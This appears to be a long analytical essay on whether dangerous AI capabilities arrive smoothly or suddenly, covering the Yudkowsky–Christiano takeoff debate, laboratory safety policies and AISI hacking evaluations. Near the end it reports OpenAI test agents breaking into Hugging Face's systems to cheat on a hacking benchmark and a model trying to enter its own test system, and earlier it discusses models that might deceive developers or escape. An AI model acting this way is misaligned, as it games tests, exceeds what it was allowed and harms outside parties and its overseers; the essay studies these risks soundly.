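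Christiano also asked whether loss curves would look distinctive when AI reached the core of general intelligence that Yudkowsky believed in. Yudkowsky asked in return whether transformers had made such curves jump, and Christiano thought they had not, or not by much. Yudkowsky added that a world-ending technology might at first show no large jump on existing tasks, but improve much faster on tasks that few people were working on.

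This exchange matters more for the question of smooth loss than Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about economic growth does. An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. Yudkowsky's view did not require a break in the loss curve before AI became dangerous, and Christiano did not expect one. The smooth curve that researchers later observed was therefore weak evidence for choosing between their views.

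### The dispute over perplexity

In the comments under the transcript, Matthew Barnett, who had written many AI questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a graph of the best results on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for testing language models. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but Barnett estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same perplexity in one or two more years. He first suggested that people found GPT-3 so impressive because OpenAI had marketed it well, then withdrew the word "marketing".

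Gwern replied that OpenAI had released the paper with almost no publicity, and that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as saying that nothing about the scores makes it obvious that a model at 0.80 bits per character will be useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. He asked at what score a language model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability would appear next, and how much money a further improvement of 0.01 would be worth. Extending the line on Barnett's graph would not answer these questions.

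Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and complained that people who expect gradual progress point to smooth lines, even though the events that matter can still be sudden. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might know where on the lines those events occur, but nobody has done so.

Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast how much people would pay for AI, what jobs it would do, and how it would score on any benchmark then in use. If his critics thought these missed the point, he wanted them to propose something else that people could measure. Barnett similarly challenged Yudkowsky to name a jump that Christiano did not expect, define it precisely and offer a bet.

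Even on Barnett's figures, GPT-3's lead was not trivial. A government that expected a dangerous ability in 2030 but saw it in 2028 would lose two years of preparation, even if the ability was only slightly ahead of a smooth trend.

### A trend without a known threshold

Gwern's objection is correct about perplexity used on its own. One commenter explained what was missing with the example of Go. Players of Go have Elo ratings, and in the usual Elo system the difference between two ratings, d, gives the first player's chance of winning:

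chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A Go program rated 400 points below a professional should win about 9% of their games, one with an equal rating should win half, and one rated 400 points higher should win about 91%. Someone who extrapolated the ratings of Go programs could estimate when the programs would start to beat professionals, because both are rated on the same scale. Perplexity has no comparable reference point for when a model can hack a network.

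Researchers can sometimes supply such marks by testing existing models. Another commenter cited Google's work on a chatbot, which found that human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. A forecast of perplexity is useful for predicting a quality like that, but less useful for predicting an ability that current models lack. Du and colleagues, for example, could identify the loss at which MMLU scores began to rise only because they had trained models past it.

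A steady trend is evidence that more change is coming, even when no threshold is known. A third commenter compared such a trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have used Moore's law to predict when the iPhone would appear, but it was a good reason to expect that people would keep finding important new uses for computers. Similarly, a falling loss can justify preparing for new abilities in general, but it does not show which safeguard a laboratory will need first.

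Christiano's preferred measures avoid part of this problem, because jobs and money matter in themselves. These measures would give the most warning if AI transforms society by automating one task after another, which *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* distinguishes from transformation by a single general system.

They would give less warning of hacking, because a model could become dangerous before anyone had earned much from that ability. Researchers can now measure hacking ability more directly, but even then progress has not been steady. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on an index of models' ability to develop attacks on realistic systems.

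### When nobody made a prediction

Gwern challenged Barnett to find anyone who had predicted in 2018 that GPT-2's behaviour would appear at about 1.5 billion parameters, and that few-shot learning would follow after at least another tenfold increase. Barnett could not, but argued that "nobody predicted it" counts against a theory only if its supporters made predictions that turned out wrong. He knew of nobody with Christiano's outlook who had called GPT-3's abilities impossible or very unlikely, and he said GPT-3 had continued existing trends, as people with that outlook generally expect.

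Barnett was right that the lack of a prediction does not refute the gradual view, but it does not support that view either. Yudkowsky told Christiano that it was not enough to be unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind GPT-3, for having clearly predicted the success of such models.

Christiano suggested settling the matter by giving odds on many events. Suppose Yudkowsky gave each of five surprising developments a 20% chance and Christiano gave each 5%. If the five were independent and none happened, that result would be (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4, times as likely on Christiano's odds as on Yudkowsky's. The argument would not have to depend on a single striking success or failure, but both men would have to state their odds beforehand.

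One participant went further and argued that the missing forecasts suggested people had not tried to predict a model's abilities from its size because it was too difficult. Anyone who could do it would have had strong commercial and safety reasons to. The absence of forecasts is reasonable evidence that forecasting was poor in 2021, though some people may have kept theirs private.

The lack of predictions weakens the claim that people could foresee abilities from smooth loss curves. It is not good evidence that abilities arrive suddenly, because people may also fail to forecast an ability that is growing steadily.

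### Large steps between models

The same participant pointed out that an ability can improve smoothly with scale and still jump from one model to the next, because developers increase scale in large steps. Their example was GPT-3's arithmetic.

The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning can illustrate this. Suppose a model's success rate on some task rises from 0 to 100% along a curve with the same shape and steepness, so that a hundredfold increase in compute takes it from 1% to 99%. The table shows what people would see if developers increased compute in steps of different sizes.

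| Increase in compute per model | Success rates of successive models | Largest single rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1%, 99% | 98 points |
| 10 times | 1%, 50%, 99% | 49 points |
| 3.2 times | 1%, 9%, 50%, 91%, 99% | 41 points |
| 1.8 times | 1%, 3%, 9%, 24%, 50%, 76%, 91%, 97%, 99% | 26 points |

The underlying curve is the same in every row. If compute budgets grew tenfold each year, a developer taking hundredfold steps would release nothing for two years and then release a model that almost always succeeds. A developer taking 1.8-fold steps would release a new model every three months and have several chances to notice the ability before it became reliable. The same progress can therefore be gradual in compute and sudden in time.

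People choose the size of the steps, so laboratories and governments have some control over how suddenly abilities appear. A laboratory can train intermediate models, or test saved copies of a large model during training. Tests during training give less warning, because the next copy may be only days or weeks away.

Competition can also fill the gaps, since several companies will usually have models of different sizes. Christiano gave a similar explanation for past jumps such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He thought too few people had been working on the problem to produce the intermediate systems, and expected fewer such jumps once AI attracted trillions of dollars. Intermediate models would reassure outsiders only if companies released or disclosed them. A laboratory that kept its models secret could surprise everyone else even if its own staff saw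 steady progress.

### Steinhardt's essays

Jacob Steinhardt, who had started his forecasting contest the previous summer, combined elements of both positions in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays from January 2022. The title comes from a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt argued that more of the same thing can produce something different in kind. For example, enough uranium packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction, but a small amount does not. He therefore expected future AI systems to differ qualitatively from existing ones, and thought researchers should use thought experiments as well as current trends to anticipate problems.

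He also argued that experimental findings often generalise surprisingly far, so studying current models remains worthwhile. A safety researcher can hold both views, because a model may gain a new ability while keeping many of its predecessors' properties. But it is hard to know in advance which findings will carry over.

### A bet on mathematics

In the comments on their discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a short-term disagreement, over whether an AI system could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano began at less than 4% and later raised his estimate to 8%.

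Christiano said that he would draw roughly straight lines through results on existing theorem-proving benchmarks, but that the forecast was uncertain because the field had a short record and little investment. His median guess, which he described as almost unconsidered, was that in five years automated systems would solve about 10% of the problems shortlisted for the Olympiad, excluding geometry and some inequalities.

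In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of that year's six problems. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of two or more. This is modest evidence, and it bears only indirectly on takeoff. The 2025 systems used training methods that hardly existed for language models in 2021, and the result does not show whether mathematical ability jumped at some level of compute or improved steadily. It does show that cautiously extending an early trend can badly underestimate progress.

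### Where the participants agreed

Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano would both tend to predict the near future by extending whatever straight lines they had. In his summary, Christiano expected smooth growth to continue until it ended the world smoothly, while he expected business as usual until the world began to end sharply. The two views could therefore be hard to tell apart for years.

Neither man was certain how smooth progress would be. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. Yudkowsky could imagine many small, profitable innovations leading to powerful AI, though he thought even that path would end in abrupt and fatal behaviour. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's economic test a 69% chance of coming true, down about 4% after the debate.

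A slow takeoff would leave more time to test weaker systems and prepare safeguards. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a commenter, Raemon, who found the slow version potentially more frightening. In a world already changing quickly, a safety plan may be out of date before anyone can carry it out, and less capable systems might cause a catastrophe before the most powerful ones exist.

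## Laboratory documents: where plans relied on predictable capabilities

AI laboratories had to decide how large a model to train next and how to prepare for its risks. Their papers, announcements and policies show what they were willing to say in public about how capabilities would arrive. Companies write funding announcements to attract investors and safety policies partly to reassure governments, so neither reveals private doubts. The numbers in a policy can be better evidence of what a laboratory expected than the reasons it gives, because testing at set intervals works only if abilities grow slowly enough between tests.

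### What the laboratories expected, 2020 to 2022

Brown and colleagues justified GPT-3's size partly by earlier trends. Each increase in the size of language models, up to 17 billion parameters, had improved results, and loss had fallen smoothly with scale. Because loss correlated with performance on many tasks, they thought it plausible that larger models would also be much better at learning from examples in their prompts, and they trained GPT-3 to test this. They did not use the loss trend to predict which abilities GPT-3 would have.

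Several of these researchers later founded Anthropic. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that its founders' scaling laws had shown how to make AI smarter in a predictable way, and that these results had partly justified training GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had measured loss, so "smarter" goes beyond what they showed. The founders were also looking back on a success, which can make the original reasoning seem more certain than it was.

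Anthropic (2021) listed scaling laws among its team's earlier research when it announced its first $124 million of funding. It planned to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, in a podcast with two of the founders, summarised the company's view that large, general AI systems can have significant benefits but "can also be unpredictable, unreliable, and opaque". This wording dates from the company's launch in May 2021, when *Anthropic is new AI research outfit* (2021) reported it.

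When Anthropic announced another $580 million in funding in 2022, it used both predictable loss and unpredictable abilities as arguments for training large models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would explore the "predictable scaling properties" of AI systems while examining the unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety problems can emerge. The announcement also cited the company's research on sudden changes in performance as a reason to study safety in large models.

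DeepMind's Gopher paper was more specific about where scale had helped. Rae and colleagues found the largest gains in reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and smaller gains in logic and mathematics. They doubted that scale would greatly improve mathematics, a forecast about a specific ability that Minerva's results soon called into question.

OpenAI stated its assumption about gradual progress most directly in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which described its plan for making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI planned to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually have AI do most of the alignment research. It expected the transition from current systems to far more capable ones to be "somewhat continuous". It warned that if there were major jumps instead, most of the lessons from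 models such as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, might not be directly useful.

OpenAI did not claim to know when its models would be able to contribute to alignment research, and gave this as a reason to start preparing early. It also acknowledged that some customers found InstructGPT, which it was already selling, much less creative than the original models, and that it had not realised this from its benchmarks.

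### Three decisions that need different forecasts

The laboratories relied on predictability when deciding whether to invest, when to start safety work and when to test. These decisions depend on different things being predictable.

| Decision | What has to be predictable | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay for a larger model | Loss, and the average benefit of lower loss | Lower loss brings little that customers want |
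| Which safety work to start, and when | Particular abilities and the order in which they arrive | A dangerous ability arrives before its safeguard |
| When to test | The most that an ability can grow between two tests | An ability goes from undetectable to dangerous between tests |

A smoothly falling loss is almost enough information for the first decision because, as Ganguli and colleagues argued, revenue from a general-purpose model depends on its average performance across many uses.

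To schedule safety work, a laboratory must predict when specific abilities will appear. Suppose a safeguard against automated hacking takes a year to build, and the laboratory's training compute grows tenfold each year. To have the safeguard ready in time, the laboratory must predict the hacking ability using models trained with a tenth of the compute of the first model that has it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming scores across a larger gap in compute, but only for problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

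OpenAI's plan also depends on the order in which abilities appear, because it works only if a model becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Loss could fall smoothly whether or not that happens. OpenAI acknowledged that even the least capable models that could help might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned.

If a laboratory tests its models often, it does not need to know when an ability will arrive, as long as the ability grows slowly enough for at least one test to detect it before it becomes dangerous. The ability must still grow somewhat smoothly, but only over the interval between tests.

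### Releasing a system because a jump seems unlikely

A laboratory might also use a trend to decide that a finished model is safe to release. In an online discussion about takeoff, one participant imagined a company with a model the size of a human brain, which made GPT-3 look as primitive as the first GPT. The model was clearly valuable but still made silly mistakes. Critics warned that it might already be deceiving its developers and might be able to take over the world if released. The company replied that AI had not yet made enormous profits or caused any minor disasters, so a sudden jump to such a dangerous system was very unlikely. It released the model, expecting any failure to be a harmless warning.

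A second participant found this scenario quite likely and said they would probably make similar arguments. They would argue from trends that, judging by the effect of earlier tenfold increases on general ability, another was extremely unlikely to produce a system that could take over the world. The first participant did not know of any scaling law for such capabilities. The second replied that they meant an intuition, not a formal law, and that they would use it to argue against a catastrophe but not against deception.

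They also had different increases in scale in mind. Reaching the size of a human brain would take about 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and perhaps 500 times as much data, or about 500,000 times the compute. The second participant thought no company could afford this in one step, so there would be intermediate systems to learn from. The first agreed there would be several steps, but pointed out that GPT-3 itself had been a step of almost a hundredfold.

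The second participant's argument is reasonable for general ability measured over several increases in scale. It is much weaker for a single dangerous ability, which can jump while the average stays on trend. The lack of earlier warnings is also weak evidence if nobody tested the previous system properly.

Even a usually reliable argument can be dangerous if a laboratory uses it often. If it were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, a laboratory that relied on it for 20 releases would have an 18% chance of being wrong at least once. The second participant acknowledged that, with so much at stake, the main question was how much risk to accept.

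A third participant gave an example of the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky had thought there was a real possibility that GPT-3 was being deceptive about its ability to balance brackets, but later discussion convinced the participant that this was unlikely. If a laboratory held back every model that somebody could imagine having hidden abilities, it might never release any models.

### Anthropic's tests at fixed multiples of compute

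Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, relied more on frequent tests than on long-range forecasts. Anthropic based it on a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, were developing. The company said it was unclear how much more scaling would produce a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but thought there was a real chance that the next generation would pose that risk (Anthropic, 2023).

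The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2, which covered models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic's statement for the UK AI Safety Summit described these levels as having an if-then structure. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would neither release it nor train more powerful models until it had the required safeguards.

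Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute means roughly how much compute a model would have needed without better training methods, and Anthropic suggested tracking it with measures such as loss on a test set. By this standard, Chinchilla would have more effective compute than Gopher, because it reached a lower loss with about the same actual compute.

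The policy therefore used the smooth loss curve to decide when to test. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 7%, so the tests would come at regular steps along that curve.

Anthropic also wanted a safety margin, so it intended its tests to trigger when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would narrowly miss the trigger at one test, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next. It would then have about two-thirds of the dangerous amount, and Anthropic could still pause in time.

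Whether this works depends on how steeply the ability rises with compute. The table uses the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, and assumes that a model becomes dangerous when it completes a harmful task in half of its attempts. At a success rate of 3%, a test with 100 attempts has a 95% chance of showing at least one success. The middle column gives the increase in compute that raises the success rate from 3% to 50%.

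| Steepness of the curve (B) | Compute increase from 3% to 50% success | Tests in that range at fourfold intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times | At least two |
| 2 | 5.7 times | At least one |
| 4 | 2.4 times | One or none |

If a test's position were random, it would fall within the range only about 63% of the time with the steepest curve. Anthropic could get more warning by testing models on easier tasks, but this helps only if models succeed at those tasks before they gain the dangerous ability.

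To set the sixfold margin correctly, Anthropic would have to know how a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute performs on its tests. That requires the kind of forecast that frequent testing was supposed to make less necessary. If no model has yet shown the dangerous ability, nobody can check whether the margin is really sixfold, twofold or absent.

Tests can also miss an ability a model already has. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could establish an upper limit on what a generative model can do. A model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task it could complete, and a partly trained model may do badly because it lacks its final fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to fine-tune models for the tests to reduce these problems, but did not expect its tests to cover every danger.

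The company also had a plan in case the margin failed. If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately restrict access to its parameters and consider deleting them. Before each training run, staff would forecast the new model's capabilities and how likely it was to reach the next level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and were not binding commitments.

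### How Anthropic changed the rules

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be. The 2024 version instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results.

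That version kept the fourfold interval but allowed six months of later improvements between tests instead of three. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left too little time to test thoroughly and improve its methods. More frequent tests can catch a faster rise in capabilities, but poor tests may miss it at any frequency.

In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it had models at the level below. It had concluded that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in groups. Using a single scale of levels had meant assuming that biological, hacking and autonomous abilities would advance roughly together.

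Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, from February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The new policy has no testing interval based on compute. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its evidence about what its models can do, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For an internal model with significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish the analysis.

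How far a model can advance between reports depends on the pace of progress. In one example, Anthropic supposes that compute and training methods each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. It would then grow threefold in the six months between reports, less than the old fourfold interval. If progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and ninefold in six months. However, the schedule applies to published reports, and Anthropic may test its models more often.

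Anthropic uses that doubling in its threshold for automated research and development. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if overall AI progress became twice as fast as both the expected pace and the best pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation was a plausible cause.

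A trend serves as a baseline for detecting a general speed-up, but not a jump in one dangerous ability. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

The new policy also weakens the commitment to pause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. For highly capable models, it commits to delays when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic later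 delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's rules also depend on what a model can do, not on how much compute was used to train it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as having High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The development requirement works only if OpenAI recognises a Critical capability while the model is still in training.

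In September 2026, after its agents had attacked another company's systems during a test, OpenAI proposed stricter practices for training models. These included safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. A developer has to show why it is safe to continue, rather than continuing until a test finds a problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also covered checks on training data, secure test environments, and live monitoring that could automatically pause a run. The guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to the use or release of finished models.

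According to The Indian Express, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said they were hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the plan would be enough but thought full implementation would be far better than current practice.

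By November OpenAI had made the proposal part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

Unexpected abilities can undermine some safety cases more easily than others, depending on the argument. If the argument is that a model cannot break into computer networks, a new ability gained during further training can make it false. An argument that the model cannot reach any network from its test environment is less vulnerable, because it does not require a complete list of the model's abilities. But a sufficiently capable model might escape. OpenAI tests for this by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, but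 these tests give less assurance about a stronger successor.

### A limit based on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using loss as one basis for safety rules. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code kept out of training. The figures below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

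| Loss on the code | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (projected) | Unknown |

Pachocki said it had not been obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities to appear in the projected range, but Free Press Journal reports him saying that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is strong testimony against forecasting abilities from loss alone, because OpenAI has a long private record of its own models' losses. The list is weaker evidence for precise thresholds, because OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses after observing both.

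Loss has not fallen at a steady rate over time either. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's progress in reducing loss accelerated steeply in 2026, which the company attributed mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. The Chinchilla results had already shown that a scaling law fitted to one training recipe is of little use in predicting a better one.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 was a projection, not his proposed limit. Later that month, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported thresholds based on perplexity and other tests. They wanted the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus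 on how well people could monitor a model.

Such a limit requires loss to fall smoothly with scale, but abilities need not improve smoothly, because a laboratory could stop training at an agreed loss without knowing what the next model would be able to do. The limit would fail if a dangerous ability appeared before a model reached that loss, or if later training added the ability without changing the measured loss. Someone still has to judge at what loss dangerous abilities might appear.

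Losses are also hard to compare between laboratories, and InfoCom points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on its private code. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki's proposal did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

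## Testing and incident records: how dangerous capabilities arrived

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues worried that a harmful ability might be absent from every model a laboratory had tested, appear in the next one, and be discovered only after release. Autonomous hacking by AI systems is now the best-documented dangerous capability, and its record only partly supports that worry. Specialists watched models get better at hacking over several years, so few doubted that the ability would come, but they were much less successful at predicting when it would arrive.

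People who argue about whether such an ability was a surprise often have different events in mind:

1. A model becomes able to do something dangerous.
2. A test shows that it can.
3. Someone predicts that a model will be able to do it.
4. Someone suffers harm because of it.

A model must have a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it, but nobody has to have forecast the ability or found it in testing first. A forecast can come years before the ability or not at all, and an attack on a real company can reveal an ability that no test had shown. A smooth loss curve could help with the forecast, but it does not show when a test will detect the ability or when someone will misuse it.

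### How fast hacking ability grew

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. It measures the trend with a set of separate tasks. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. It then calculates the length of task, in expert time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

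AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of this length at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Those rates amount to about 2.8-fold and almost sixfold growth per year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied.

The February estimate did not depend on one unusual model, since leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks. But AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a law, and its estimate nearly halved in three months, which makes it a weak basis for a forecast.

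### Why a test at its ceiling cannot settle the matter

AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. A model that always solves a 12-hour task would get the same score whether it failed at a 15-hour task or could solve a 100-hour one.

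Suppose models can complete two-hour tasks, and the length of task they can complete has been doubling every 4.7 months. The next model completes eight-hour tasks instead of the expected four-hour ones. This may be a one-time jump, with progress then continuing at its old rate, or progress may now be twice as fast.

| Months later | One jump, then the old rate | Twice the old rate | What 12-hour tasks can show |
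|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 4.7 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 9.4 | 16 hours | 32 hours | More than 12 hours |
| 14.1 | 32 hours | 128 hours | More than 12 hours |

The explanations only start to differ after the models have outgrown the tasks.

Some people thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, partly because both scored close to the maximum on many benchmarks, which made them hard to compare, and partly because some of the scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead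 of it.

### From half an attack to a whole one

AISI also builds "ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

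The average number of steps completed rose moderately, while complete attacks went from never succeeding to succeeding sometimes, as one would expect when an attack needs every step to work. Anyone who followed the average had some warning that complete attacks were getting closer.

That warning would not have given a reliable date, because the steps are probably not equally hard. If they were, and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about a fifth of its attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none of ten, which would happen only about 9% of the time under those assumptions.

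AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Still, both results suggest improvement, and AISI concludes that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model. A laboratory that tested only when launching a new model could miss such a change.

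The ranges were easier than most real targets because they had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results show that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network once it had access. AISI would not say whether it could do the same to a well-defended one.

### Abilities that existed before a test showed them

A model's score also depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculated its doubling times, to compare old and new models. It examined the effect of this limit in *More compute, more capability*. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the shorter hacking tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million.

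Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best models could complete from roughly 2 hours to 14. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, because it exceeds the longest task in the collection. The number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which are also the most like a real attack.

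The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, and for models from the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. A forecast of hacking ability therefore needs an assumption about how much an attacker can afford to spend on tokens.

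Sometimes nobody has spent the money to find out what a model can do. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a weakness from building an attack on a known one, where Mythos Preview was clearly far ahead. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model, 21 organisations recorded serious weaknesses at 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

The figures may partly reflect the scale of the search, for which Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits, rather than a sudden new ability. Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the same weaknesses. Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness in curl, a widely checked program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Earlier models may have had much of this ability for months before anyone used it on such a scale.

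### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. They were trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. According to a timeline by the blogger Willison (2026), researchers had published the benchmark on 11 May. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

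The next day, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone, although the details would have been hard to predict. On several independent benchmarks, the best models had already found weaknesses in real software and built attacks that used them. AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, could consistently take over a simulated company network. Expert assessments supported the same conclusion.

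This evidence predates the break-in, so it is more than hindsight, but the author applied it to this kind of event only afterwards. It also came from testing finished models, not from extending a curve. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, someone relying on the trend would have expected a model that good in about November. By July, the latest test results gave good reason to expect such an ability, but the earlier trend alone did not.

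OpenAI states that an internal research prototype, which it did not intend to release, was mainly responsible for the incident, so outsiders could not have tested the most important model. The models were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The public record of hacking ability therefore lags behind the abilities of the companies' internal models, by an amount that outsiders don't know.

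Nobody had asked the models to attack a real company, and a benchmark score for hacking measures how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to try uninvited. AISI had earlier described a smaller case of this behaviour, when a model given an impossible task tried to get into the testing system itself.

Marcus writes in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected the break-in. The test itself caused the harm, so safeguards added after testing would have come too late.

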